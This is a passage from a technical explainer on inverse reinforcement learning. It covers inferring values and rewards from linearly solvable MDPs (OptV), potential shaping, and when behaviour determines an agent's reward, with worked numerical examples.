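| Far | 0.043 | −3.14 | 50% near, 50% far | 82% near, 18% far |
| Near | 0.192 | −1.65 | 50% charger, 50% far | 96% charger, 4% far |
| Charger | 1 | 0 | Task ends | Task ends |

The value of near, −1.65, consists of −1 for the step, −0.52 for the control cost, and −0.13 for the remaining chance of drifting to far. V therefore reflects control cost as well as what a state leads to. Two states equally close to the goal can differ in value because the agent has to push harder from one of them. Todorov's 2009 paper calls this a preference for error tolerance, meaning that a state is worth more when the task can succeed from it in several ways.

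### Inverting the formula

Taking logarithms of the formula for the best transitions gives

ln [u(x'|x)/p(x'|x)] = V(x') − ln G(x).

The observer can compute the left side from the log and the baseline. On the right, the current state x appears only in G(x), which is the same for every next state. Subtracting one next state's equation from another's therefore eliminates G(x).

Suppose that from state A the baseline leads to B or C with equal probability, and the log shows B following A 80% of the time and C 20%. Then

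V(B) − V(C) = ln (0.8/0.5) − ln (0.2/0.5) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

This bias incurs a penalty of 0.19 per step and raises the agent's expected value by 0.42. If the baseline were 80/20, the difference inferred from the same log would be zero, so the calculation depends on knowing p.

Hotz and Miller's subtraction is similar, but it gives differences in Q, which combine an action's immediate reward with the value of what follows. Here the observer gets V alone, because the model fixes the cost of control in advance.

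The result is in units of the control cost. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the same model, multiplies the KL cost by a weight λ. The log-ratio then equals a difference in V divided by λ, so with λ = 3 the example gives 4.16 instead of 1.39. This weight corresponds to the temperature in the soft Bellman equation, and an observer cannot infer it from transitions alone, for the same reason. If the agent discounts by a factor γ, the log-ratios give differences in γV, so the observer must also know γ to recover V. Discounting also makes the Bellman equation nonlinear in z, although the formula for the transitions keeps the same form. Most work on these models avoids this complication by not discounting, including *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which considers tasks that end in a terminal state.

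Rewards follow from values by subtraction:

r(x) = V(x) − ln G(x).

In the corridor, an observer who sees the 96/4 split from near and the 82/18 split from far can work out that V(charger) − V(far) = 3.14 and V(near) − V(far) = 1.49. Putting these into the formula for r gives −1 for both near and far, the example's original rewards. The observer doesn't need to know the overall level of V, because adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to ln G(x), and the constant cancels. The rewards before the end of the task are therefore unique, which general IRL does not guarantee.

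This last step matters if the observer wants to predict what the agent will do somewhere else. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, warns that a value function may apply only to dynamics similar to those it was learned under, whereas a reward function can be used to find a new policy under different dynamics. If someone moves the charger to the other end of the corridor, the old values will send the robot the wrong way. The observer would have to compute the rewards, assign the final reward to the new location, and solve the linear equations again.

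### Which states can be compared

The subtraction requires at least two possible next states. If A always leads to B, both u(B|A) and p(B|A) are 1, so the log-ratio is zero and the equation reduces to V(B) = ln G(A). This holds for any value of B, because G(A) is then just z(B). We therefore can't infer the values of states from an internal process that runs through them in a fixed sequence, even if the agent cares a great deal about reaching the end.

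The observer can compare the values of two states that share a predecessor, and can chain these comparisons together. If A leads to B or C, and D leads to C or E, then the observer can compare B with E through C. When such chains link all the states, the differences determine V up to one additive constant. If the states fall into two unlinked groups, each group has its own unknown constant, and the observer cannot tell from the transitions whether one group is better than the other.

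Groups of this kind can occur in ordinary environments. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a grid with cells coloured like a chessboard. An agent that moves one cell up, down, left or right always lands on the other colour, so the cells it chooses between are always the same colour. The observer could add 100 to the value of every black cell without changing any predicted transition. If the agent can also stay where it is, its options include both colours, which links all the cells into one group.

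The idea of linked states comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which used it in a different method that learns a reward by trying to tell an expert's behaviour from an imitator's. The condition is less reliable there. Cao and colleagues prove that it works when each action has one certain outcome, but *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that in some environments all the states are linked and the method still fails to recover the reward. A link can mislead, for example, when a single action leads at random to either of two states, because those states share a predecessor but the agent never chose between them. This cannot happen in Todorov's model, because the agent can always shift the odds between any two states that the baseline allows.

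If C could follow A but never follows any state in a finite log, the estimate of V(C) goes to minus infinity. *ChoiceRank* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2016) gives the exact condition for a finite and unique estimate in a model of people moving between linked web pages. In the weighted version of that model, the probability of going from one page to another is proportional to the link's weight times the destination page's "strength". This is Todorov's formula with the baseline as the weights and z as the strengths. The condition uses a graph with an arrow from state i to state j whenever both were available and j occurred. A finite and unique estimate exists, up to scale, only if every state can be reached from every other along these arrows.

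The links between states also have to be strong enough, because errors accumulate along a chain. If the observer sees the robot leave A 100 times, the estimate of 1.39 for V(B) − V(C) has a standard error of about 0.25. A chain of 25 independent, equally precise comparisons would have a standard error of 1.25, nearly as large as the 1.39 estimate. Qu, Galichon and colleagues (2023), in *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling*, cite several studies showing that the precision of estimates in such models depends on how well connected the comparisons are. Long corridors of states with few cross-links are therefore the hardest to value accurately.

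### Comparisons that disagree

When two states share more than one predecessor, the model is testable, because the transitions from each predecessor must imply the same difference in value between the two states. The battery log from the office robot fails this test if high and low readings are equally likely under the baseline. After a low reading, high and low follow in a ratio of 9 to 1, which implies V(high) − V(low) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. After a high reading, the ratio is 1 to 1, which implies a difference of zero, so no pair of values fits both cases.

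The two rows may disagree because the baseline is wrong. If searching usually drained the battery, so that high would follow high only 10% of the time without control, both rows would give ln 9. The state may also leave out something, such as how many cans are nearby, or the robot may not be the kind of agent Todorov describes. The observer can't tell from the inconsistency which explanation is right, but noticing it keeps them from reporting a value gap that the data don't support.

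### OptV

In a real log, sampling error makes different chains give slightly different answers. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) combines all the comparisons with an algorithm called OptV, which finds the values that make the whole log most probable. OptV needs the baseline p and pairs (x, x') of successive states, but not the actions. The pairs need not come from complete trajectories.

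Let b(x) be the number of times the log leaves state x, and a(x') the number of times it arrives at x'. Apart from a term that does not involve V, the negative log-likelihood is

L(V) = −Σ a(x') V(x') + Σ b(x) ln Σ p(x'|x) exp V(x').

The first term is linear in V and the second is a sum of log-sum-exps, which are convex, so L is convex too. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum, and standard methods find it quickly. The same function isn't convex when written in terms of z, and Dvijotham and Todorov found that minimising it in that form was slower and sometimes ended in a local minimum.

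Unlike maximum-entropy IRL, OptV never has to solve the agent's decision problem. It finds the values first and then computes the rewards with the subtraction above. Dvijotham and Todorov also built OptQ, a version that searches over rewards directly. With a separate number for every state, OptQ gives the same answer as OptV, but it has to solve the linear equations at every step and is much slower.

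L depends only on the totals a and b, so an observer who knows just the number of arrivals and departures at each state gets the same estimate as one who also knows which state followed which. Maystre and Grossglauser applied this to browsing data, where privacy often prevents anyone from tracking users between pages. They fitted the unweighted model to the traffic at each page of the English Wikipedia, which has more than two million pages, and compared its predictions with the actual clicks on each link. The predictions were accurate there and on a Hungarian news site. This is good evidence that the formula can describe how people move through a network, but weaker evidence about value, since a page's strength could reflect how prominent its title is or how many people have heard of it.

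However, the totals are enough only if the model is true. In the battery log, about 64% of all readings are high. From this figure and an even baseline, OptV would return V(high) − V(low) = ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59 and predict that high follows either reading 64% of the time. This prediction would match the totals, so an observer would have to check the pairs to discover that the real figures are 50% after a high reading and 90% after a low one.

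### How well it worked

Dvijotham and Todorov tested OptV on a grid with obstacles, where an agent could try to move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally. Each attempt succeeded 90% of the time and otherwise landed the agent in another neighbouring cell. The discount factor was 0.5. The grid was an ordinary decision problem with actions rather than a linearly solvable one, so OptV's model of it was slightly wrong. OptV's baseline gave each possible next cell equal probability.

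OptV recovered a value function very similar to the true one. A policy based on it had a 6% higher cost than the best possible policy on the smallest grid (size 9) and a 0.3% higher cost on a grid of size 40. Two earlier methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, recovered the policy exactly but did not return a value function. Ng and Russell's method led to a value function quite different from the true one. Maximum-entropy IRL gave the same answer as OptV but took about 20 times as long.

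All the methods received the exact frequencies that an infinite log would show, so the test shows little about how much data OptV needs. Two other experiments are more informative. Todorov's 2009 paper used simulated data from a car that had to drive over a hill and park. The log had 20 transitions from each of about 10,000 states, and the algorithm could not infer values for states where none of the transitions landed. Dvijotham and Todorov simulated a pendulum that had to swing like a metronome. With 12,000 transitions and a separate value for each state, OptV did quite poorly. A version that built V from 10 smooth bumps, moving and reshaping them to fit the data, recovered V quite accurately. Smoothness is an extra assumption about the agent's values, and with a finite log much of the estimate may depend on it.

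In both simulations, the agent was an optimal controller of exactly the kind the model assumes, so the simulations test the algorithm, not whether any animal or machine behaves this way. Researchers have since applied OptV to worms.

### Maximum-entropy IRL as a special case

The agreement between OptV and maximum-entropy IRL on the grid was not a coincidence. Since G(x) = z(x) exp[−r(x)], the best transitions can also be written as

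u(x'|x) = exp[r(x)] p(x'|x) z(x') / z(x).

The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of such terms. Each z in the middle appears once on top and once underneath, so they all cancel except the first and the last. The last is the exponential of the final reward, which leaves

probability of trajectory = (its probability under the baseline) × exp(its total reward) / z(first state).

If the baseline gives every trajectory the same probability, a trajectory's probability under the optimal policy is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used this formula for maximum-entropy IRL in 2008. Dvijotham and Todorov conclude that maximum-entropy IRL solves the inverse problem for one of Todorov's models with a uniform baseline. Until then, it had been unclear which decision problem the method inverted.

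A uniform baseline and maximum entropy can give different probabilities when states have different numbers of successors. In the earlier example of three equally good routes home, a baseline that makes every exit from a junction equally likely gives the left-hand route a probability of 1/2, while maximum entropy gives it 1/3. The two models agree only if the second junction gets an additional reward of ln 2. An observer who switches between them will therefore infer different rewards from the same trips, and the difference depends on how many exits each junction has.

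This result also explains why the 2008 formula predicted that the fair coin in the earlier example would land on the winning side 88% of the time. That prediction is correct for an agent that can bias the coin, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence, but wrong for one that can only accept or decline the toss.

### Continuous time

Many internal variables, such as a hormone level or a firing rate, change smoothly, so discrete states don't describe them well. Kappen (2005) found a continuous version of the model independently of Todorov, and both built on a result that Fleming and Mitter had published in 1982. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, write that for decades nobody used such results to solve control problems.

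In this version, the state x drifts at a rate a(x) without control, and random noise of size σ disturbs it. The agent adds a push c, which acts through the same channels as the noise and incurs a cost of |c|²/2σ² per unit of time. This is again the KL cost, because over a short time h the possible next states form a bell curve of the same width with or without the push, which only moves the centre. The KL divergence between the two curves is h|c|²/2σ², as Todorov (2014) shows in the lecture slides *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*.

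If the agent can push every variable equally, the best push is

c(x) = σ² ∇V(x) = σ² ∇ ln z(x),

where ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction and steepness of the fastest increase. The agent always pushes straight uphill in value, and pushes harder where the slope is steeper. An observer can measure the average drift at each point, subtract a(x), divide by σ², and add up the slopes along a path to get the difference in V between its ends.

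For Kalman's controller with k = 3, the push is −3x, so the slope of V is −3x/σ² and V is −1.5x²/σ² plus a constant. Putting this into the continuous Bellman equation gives a reward of −1.5x²/σ² plus a constant. The penalty on x² is therefore three times the penalty of 1/(2σ²) on the squared force, which matches the earlier answer of q = 3. In the earlier calculation the observer had to assume that the cost was quadratic, but here the observer measures the slope separately at each point and so would detect a cost of some other shape.

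The inferred values depend strongly on the noise level. With σ² = 1, a deviation of 1 lowers V by 1.5, but with σ² = 0.1, the same pushes imply that it lowers V by 15. In this model, a given push has a higher control cost when there is less noise, so an agent that makes the same pushes in a less noisy system must care more about the outcome. Todorov's 2009 paper lists this coupling between noise and control cost among the model's limitations. Because of it, misjudging the noise level leads to an error in the size of the inferred values.

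The formula for c also rules out some behaviour entirely. The push follows the gradient of V, and V must rise as much as it falls around any closed loop. Suppose the baseline has no drift and an observer finds two internal variables circling a central point at a steady rate. Following the push around the circle would raise V continuously, but V must have its original value back at the starting point. Any rotation beyond that of the baseline therefore contradicts the model.

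The discrete model has the same restriction. Suppose an agent moves clockwise 80% of the time around a ring of three states, A, B and C, where the baseline is equally likely to move in either direction. The agent then prefers B to C when it is in A, C to A when it is in B, and A to B when it is in C, each time by ln 4. No value function can fit these preferences, because every state would have to be better than the next one clockwise.

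This may look like a serious defect, because an agent that patrols a building or breathes in and out has good reason to move in cycles. Adding a variable to the state sometimes removes the problem. The metronome pendulum swings back and forth indefinitely, but its state includes its velocity. Its position changes at a rate equal to that velocity even without control, so the circulation belongs to the baseline. If no such variable is available, the observer should conclude that the model is wrong for these states and not report the best-fitting values.

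Including velocity creates another difficulty. A force on a car or a pendulum changes only its velocity, so we can infer from the push how V varies with velocity but not how it varies with position. Adding any function of position to V would leave the force unchanged, if the reward can change with it. This is the continuous form of the problem of unlinked states. Todorov's supplementary notes to *Efficient computation of optimal actions* explain that each step in the car simulation could end in a block of grid cells two wide in position and nine in velocity. Neighbouring positions were linked by the rounding to a grid, not because the driver could choose between them.

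### Can real agents choose their transitions?

One objection is that no real agent has this much freedom. The can-collecting robot can choose to search, wait or recharge, but it can't set the probability that a search will leave its battery high. Todorov acknowledges that the model requires control and noise to be able to cause the same transitions, and calls this a significant limitation, since it excludes disturbances that the agent can't produce or counter.

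Dvijotham and Todorov reply in 2010 that ordinary decision problems are often idealisations as well. Physical systems usually have continuous controls and dynamics of their own, and a short list of discrete actions describes them no better. They also offer a way to translate ordinary problems into the new form, called embedding. For each state, the observer looks for a baseline p and a state reward under which every real action would have the right total reward:

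r(x,a) = r(x) − KL( T(·|x,a) ‖ p(·|x) ) for every action a.

Finding the unknown p and r(x) mostly involves solving linear equations. When each action has one certain outcome, p is proportional to the exponential of the action's reward. On low charge, the robot gets 2 for waiting and, in the original example, 0 for recharging, so the embedded baseline is 88% waiting and 12% recharging. The observed split of 10% waiting and 90% recharging gives γ[V(high) − V(low)] = ln 9 + 2 ≈ 4.2, matching the result from the soft Bellman equation for the same rewards.

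Dvijotham and Todorov show in their 2012 chapter that this agreement is general, because Todorov's model is equivalent to the soft model when outcomes are deterministic. The uniqueness comes from putting the rewards of actions into the baseline, which the observer must already know, whereas the soft model leaves those rewards open. An embedded baseline may therefore summarize which actions bring immediate reward, rather than describe what the system would do if left alone.

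When actions have random outcomes, the embedding is only an approximation, because the agent in the embedded problem can do things that the original agent could not. In Todorov's 2006 test on a grid with random costs, the optimal values in the original and embedded problems had an R² of 0.986 (1 would mean a perfect linear relation). In his 2009 test, on a machine that wears out and needs repairs, the R² was 0.993, and the resulting policy performed 0.9% worse than the best one, while a random policy performed 64% worse. Todorov had no error bounds for the method, and Dvijotham and Todorov state that the quality of the values recovered in the inverse problem is not guaranteed.

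In all these problems, the agent had several actions that led to different places. Embedding is likely to do worse where the agent has less influence. Suppose the robot can only wait while a colleague decides whether to bring it a can, and the colleague does so half the time. With an even baseline, the log matches the baseline exactly, so OptV would assign equal value to getting a can and not getting one, even though the robot may want the can very much and be unable to affect the outcome. The inverse embedding excludes this case by requiring as many actions as there are possible next states, along with known transition probabilities and known rewards for the actions. An observer with only a list of internal states usually could not check any of these conditions.

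## Why behaviour leaves rewards and values undetermined

In Todorov's model, each record of transitions determines one set of value differences. The soft Bellman model leaves both rewards and values undetermined, and Cao and colleagues proved the exact extent of this ambiguity. Even an observer who has unlimited data and knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature cannot rule out any value function from the agent's policy.

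### Any function of state can be the value function

Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, a discount factor γ below 1, and any function V that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 establishes that exactly one reward function makes π the soft-optimal policy and V its value function:

r(x,a) = τ ln π(a|x) + V(x) − γ Σ T(x'|x,a) V(x'), summing over next states x'.

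No other reward can work, because the formula is just a rearrangement of the identity τ ln π(a|x) = Q(x,a) − V(x). It remains to check that this reward really produces the chosen V, however arbitrary the choice was. If V gives the value of each next state, the Q of an action under this reward is τ ln π(a|x) + V(x). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation is then

τ ln Σ exp[Q(x,a)/τ] = V(x) + τ ln Σ π(a|x) = V(x), summing over actions a,

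because the probabilities sum to 1. So V solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution, and the softmax of Q gives back π.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent facts. That leaves n free numbers, which are the values of the n states. With 1,000 states and four actions, the observer has 3,000 facts about 4,000 unknowns. A longer record of behaviour makes those facts more precise but doesn't add new ones.

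### An example with two states

Suppose an agent has two states, A and B, and in each it can stay or move to the other. The discount factor is 0.9, the temperature is 1, and the agent always chooses each action with probability 0.5. Since ln 0.5 = −0.693, setting V to zero in both states gives every action a reward of −0.693. Setting V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 10 gives different rewards. The formula gives moving from A to B, for example, a reward of −0.693 + 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9.693.

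| | V(A) | V(B) | Stay in A | Move to B | Stay in B | Move to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rewards | 0 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Deposit rewards | 0 | 10 | −0.693 | −9.693 | 0.307 | 9.307 |

The second set of rewards works like a refundable deposit. Compared with the flat rewards, the agent loses 9 when it enters B, gains 1 for every step it begins there, and gets the 9 back when it leaves. The gain of 1 per step exactly compensates for the delay in getting the 9 back, so these changes give the agent no reason to enter B, avoid it or leave it sooner. The agent behaves as it would with flat rewards, although B is now worth 10 more than A. Reversing the signs of all three changes would also leave its behaviour the same but make B worth 10 less than A, so the observer can't even tell which state the agent is better off in.

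### Potential shaping

Any function of state can play the part of the deposit. Choose a function Φ, called a potential, and change the reward to

r(x,a) + Φ(x) − γ Σ T(x'|x,a) Φ(x').

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that changes of this form, now called potential shaping, leave the optimal policies unchanged. Along any trajectory, each step subtracts the discounted potential of the next state, and the following step adds it back. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent's actions don't affect it. The deposit rewards are the flat rewards shaped with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, and the shaping adds Φ to the values.

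Conversely, two rewards that produce the same policy in a soft-optimal agent must differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who proved it for the economists' model with hidden rewards. The result fails for an agent that always takes the best action, because raising the reward of an action it already prefers does not change its behaviour. The set of rewards that fit such an agent is therefore larger.

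As noted earlier, the reward τ ln π(a|x) fits any such policy and makes V zero everywhere, so an agent with this reward would gain nothing by looking ahead. For every far-sighted agent, there is therefore a short-sighted agent that acts identically in the same environment. Even clear signs of planning in an agent's behaviour therefore don't establish that it values what it appears to be planning for.

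A more sophisticated algorithm does not remove this ambiguity. Kang analyses the adversarial method of learning rewards mentioned earlier and finds that, with perfect training in a deterministic environment, the learned score equals ln π, the log of the agent's probability of choosing each action in a given state. The observer could have computed that by counting the agent's choices.

### Unknown temperature and discount factor

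The observer rarely knows the temperature or the discount factor. The temperature sets only the units of reward, as explained earlier. The discount factor is a bigger problem, because the formula gives a compatible reward for every V at every γ. If the agent in the example had a discount factor of 0.5, a deposit of 5 with interest of 5 per step would explain its 50/50 choices just as well, and B would again be worth 10 more. Van der Laan and colleagues assume that γ is known, because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions or other information.

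In the two-state example, the observer knows one choice probability for each state but has six unknowns: four rewards, the temperature and the discount factor. Even if the temperature and discount factor are known, the observer cannot recover the overall level of reward, because adding 1 to every reward adds 1/(1 − γ) to every value and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. "Unique" below therefore means unique up to an additive constant, unless the observer already knows one of the rewards.

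### Why linearly solvable problems give one answer

Todorov's agent chooses its next state directly, so its "action" is x' itself. Its control cost, ln [u(x'|x)/p(x'|x)], splits into two parts. The average of −ln u is the entropy bonus of the soft model at a temperature of 1, and ln p is a reward for the transition, fixed by the baseline. The total reward for going from x to x' is therefore r(x) + ln p(x'|x). Putting this into Cao and colleagues' formula, without discounting, gives

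r(x) + ln p(x'|x) = ln u(x'|x) + V(x) − V(x')

V(x') = ln [u(x'|x)/p(x'|x)] + V(x) − r(x)

V(y) − V(z) = ln [u(y|x)/p(y|x)] − ln [u(z|x)/p(z|x)].

The last line is the earlier comparison of two possible next states, here y and z, with V(x) − r(x) in place of ln G(x). Potential shaping would add Φ(x) − Φ(x') to the left side of the first line. The model does not allow this term, because r may depend only on the current state and the observer already knows p. The only exception is a potential that is equal at all the states the agent can choose between. This exception is why unlinked groups of states keep their separate constants.

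V is unique only if both restrictions hold. If the reward could vary with the next state, any V would fit the behaviour again. Any V would also fit if p were unknown. For example, the 50/50 agent would value B 10 points above A if the uncontrolled system went to A in all but about one step in 8,000.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually restore uniqueness with a reference action. Suppose the observer knows the reward of one action, a₀, in every state. Rearranging the formula for that action gives

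V(x) = r(x,a₀) − τ ln π(a₀|x) + γ Σ T(x'|x,a₀) V(x').

Only V is unknown in this equation. It is the Bellman equation for an agent that always takes a₀, so it has exactly one solution. The formula then gives the rewards of all other actions, with no undetermined constant. The method fails if the agent never takes a₀ in some state, because the logarithm is then infinite, or if the observer has the wrong γ or transition probabilities.

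In the two-state example, suppose the observer knows that staying has a reward of −0.693 in A and 0.307 in B. The equation for B is V(B) = 0.307 + 0.693 + 0.9 V(B), so V(B) = 10, and similarly V(A) = 0. If the observer instead assumes that staying has a reward of zero in both states, they infer a value of 6.93 for both states and a reward of zero for all four state-action pairs. They would infer the same even if the agent had the deposit rewards, and they could not detect the mistake from the data.

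Kang calls the reference action a normalization rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. It doesn't limit how well the model fits behaviour, but an observer who sets the reference reward to zero for convenience has chosen the value function rather than discovered it. The method is more convincing when the reference reward comes from outside the model, as in Rust's study, where the reference action was replacing the engine and the cost of a new engine was known.

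Van der Laan and colleagues showed in 2026 that knowing the average reward in each state under some reference policy is enough, so the observer does not need a single reference action. The observer can follow the common convention and assume that rewards average zero across the actions in each state. A better option is to measure some rewards directly in a separate data set and use their averages.

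### Rewards that depend only on the state

When rewards depend only on the state, as in Ng and Russell's condition, actions differ only in where they lead. For every state x and action a, compared with some fixed action a₀,

τ ln [π(a|x)/π(a₀|x)] = γ Σ [T(x'|x,a) − T(x'|x,a₀)] V(x').

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits the policy if and only if some V solves all these equations. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so many policies have no solution, which makes the assumption testable. A solution is unique up to an added constant if and only if, for every non-constant function of state, there is some state where the function's expected value at the next step depends on the action. In the two-state example, the equations give V(A) = V(B), which rules out the deposit rewards because they depend on the action.

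The condition fails when the agent has too little influence, as with the robot waiting for its colleague to bring a can. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case, in which the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. Adding 10 to the reward of one state then has no effect on behaviour.

Behaviour can also fail to determine the reward when actions clearly affect what happens next. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and from each of them one action always leads to B while the other leads to A or C with equal probability. Adding 100 to the reward of A and subtracting 100 from the reward of C leaves their average reward and the agent's choices unchanged, so an observer can't tell whether A is much better than C or much worse. Cao and colleagues show that this kind of failure cannot happen if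 every action has only one possible outcome, or if each state offers as many independent actions as it has possible next states. In those cases the reward is unique exactly when all the states are linked in the sense described earlier.

### Two discount factors, two environments, several experts

Another approach is to watch a second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor. Suppose the rewards are the deposit rewards and the discount factor is 0.5. Interest of 1 per step no longer compensates this less patient agent for tying up its deposit. B is still worth 10 more than A, but only 5 when discounted by one step, and entering costs 9. The difference of 4 gives odds of e⁴, about 55 to 1, so the agent stays in A 98% of the time and leaves B 98% of the time. With flat rewards it would still choose 50/50.

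In this example, where the patient agent is indifferent, the gap in value is the second agent's log-odds divided by the difference between the discount factors, which is 4/(0.9 − 0.5) = 10. Dividing by a small difference magnifies errors. If the second discount factor were 0.89, the log-odds would be 0.1, a split of 52.5% to 47.5%. A sampling error that raised the log-odds to 0.15 would raise the estimated gap from 10 to 15. Cao and colleagues warn that their uniqueness results are useful in practice only if the equations are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution.

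Their Theorem 2 gives the general condition. Two environments, with transition probabilities T and T̃ and discount factors γ and γ̃, are "value-distinguishing" if any functions w and w̃ that satisfy

w(x) − γ Σ T(x'|x,a) w(x') = w̃(x) − γ̃ Σ T̃(x'|x,a) w̃(x') for every x and a

include at least one constant function. If two soft-optimal agents share a reward and a known temperature, and their environments meet this condition, then either no reward fits both policies or exactly one does. Each side of the equation is a potential shaping. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the method fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way.

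In the earlier chessboard grid, every move changes colour, so an agent visits black cells on every other step however patient it is. A bonus for every black cell therefore has no influence on how agents behave, so it cannot be inferred from what they do. Adding agents with other discount factors does not help, and rearranging the board helps only if some move then lets an agent stay on the same colour.

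The behaviour of several experts determines the reward, up to an additive constant, if and only if no other change of reward is a potential shaping in all their environments. This follows from Theorem 1, because a change is undetectable across all the environments only if it is undetectable in each one. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that replacing the entropy bonus with another smooth, strongly convex function of the policy changes the recovered reward but not the condition for uniqueness. The result does not extend to experts that always take the best action, or that take it except for random errors at a fixed rate.

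All these methods assume that the experts share a reward. This is doubtful for people, since someone less patient may well have different tastes too. It's safer to move the same agent between environments, as long as its rewards stay the same and it has time to adapt to each one.

### Agents with a deadline

A deadline can provide the same variety from a single agent. If the agent's rewards stay fixed over time but its task ends at a known moment, its values and behaviour change as the deadline approaches. If nothing after the deadline matters to the agent, the log-odds of two actions on the last step equal the difference in their rewards divided by the temperature. In the two-state example, an agent with the deposit rewards would then stay in A on its last step more than 99.9% of the time, while one with flat rewards would still choose 50/50.

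Kim and colleagues analysed this case for environments where the outcome of every action is certain and the agent starts from a known state. In these environments, an observer can always infer from behaviour how the agent ranks whole trajectories. To infer the reward of each single action, the observer has to solve a set of linear equations, each of which adds up the rewards of the steps in one trajectory. The solution is unique if the trajectories combine the possible steps in enough different proportions. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random outcomes and to tasks with a known final reward.

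When each action has only one possible outcome, behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if the agent can reach every state, can stay where it starts, and has a distant enough deadline. A chessboard grid where every move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour fails the second condition. All trajectories of a given length from the same starting cell visit the same number of black cells, so a bonus for black cells adds the same amount to each and leaves behaviour unchanged.

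### What more data can and cannot do

In recent statistical work, Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares rule to select one reward from the set that fits the expert's policy, and they prove bounds on how far an estimate from a finite record will be from that reward. They state explicitly that the rule selects a representative of the set and does not remove the ambiguity. The bounds therefore apply to the distance from the selected reward, which need not be the agent's own.

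The strongest convergence rates are for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories, so quadrupling the data halves the error. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors when each action has only one possible outcome and the model is correct. When outcomes are random, it is still unknown whether any method is both statistically optimal and fast enough to run.

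The error in these rates counts a change in the reward more heavily the more it affects behaviour. They also rest on the assumption that every combination of features has some effect. If two features differ only by a potential shaping, shifting weight from one to the other does not change any choice, so the observer will never learn how to divide the weight between them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their analysis still applies after all the weights that produce the same behaviour are merged.

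### When the ambiguity matters

An observer who only wants to imitate the agent needs only its policy, so the ambiguity in the reward doesn't matter. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it also doesn't matter for comparing policies in the same environment. Potential shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states, so the difference between two policies' values stays the same. The observer can therefore make these comparisons using ln π in place of the unknown reward, and van der Laan and colleagues derive confidence intervals for the results.

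The same argument covers changes that only remove options. Suppose someone blocks the exit from B in the two-state example. With flat rewards, an agent that entered B would lose its freedom to vary its choices. With deposit rewards, it would also lose the refund but collect interest forever. Under both sets of rewards, the agent would now stay in A about 84% of the time.

Van der Laan and colleagues point out that when the discount factor or the transitions change, comparisons between policies generally depend on which of the compatible rewards is correct. In economics, Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their behaviour under the old policy may mislead. Cao and colleagues give this as a reason to look for the specific rewards that agents face, rather than any reward that reproduces their behaviour.

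Suppose the agent in the example acts by pressing one of two buttons, and someone swaps the wiring so that "stay" moves the agent and "move" keeps it in place. With flat rewards, it will still choose 50/50. With deposit rewards, its behaviour depends on what triggers the deposit and refund. If arriving in B triggers the deposit and leaving triggers the refund, the agent will also choose 50/50, because Ng, Harada and Russell's result holds in every environment when the shaping depends on where the agent actually goes. But if the button presses trigger them, the agent can stay in B and collect 9.307 on every step by pressing "move". At each step, it will favour the button that takes it to B or keeps it there by about 66 million to 1. In the original record, each button always had the same effect, so an observer could not tell which of these agents they were watching.

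Skalse and colleagues (2023) provide a general way to decide which uses of an inferred reward are safe. A source of data is good enough for a use if every change to the reward that would leave the data the same also makes no difference to that use. A record from one environment is good enough for imitation, but not for predicting behaviour after the buttons are rewired.

The environment can also change because another agent in it changes its behaviour. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds, such as rangers choosing where to patrol and poachers choosing where to hunt. Suppose the rangers always patrol the north of a park and the poachers usually hunt in the south. The poachers may be avoiding the rangers, or there may be more animals in the south. The rangers need to know which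 before they move their patrols, but they cannot find out by recording the same patrols for longer. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no algorithm given data from only one fixed pair of policies can guarantee the leader a nearly optimal policy with a probability above one half, even with unlimited data.

They recommend that the leader vary its policy to learn about the follower's rewards from its responses. With their algorithm, the leader's shortfall from its best possible result falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of interactions, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a faster rate in the hardest games. The guarantee assumes that the follower chooses by a softmax and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features.

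## The baseline and the charge of circularity

Todorov's model gives a unique answer only because the observer already knows the baseline p, the transitions that would occur without control. An engineer who simulates a car on a hill knows it, having written the equations of motion. But nobody has seen what an animal's drives or a network's activations would do without control, which invites the objection that the method only returns what the observer put into it. The argument goes like this:

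1. The observer infers values from the gap between the observed transitions and the baseline.
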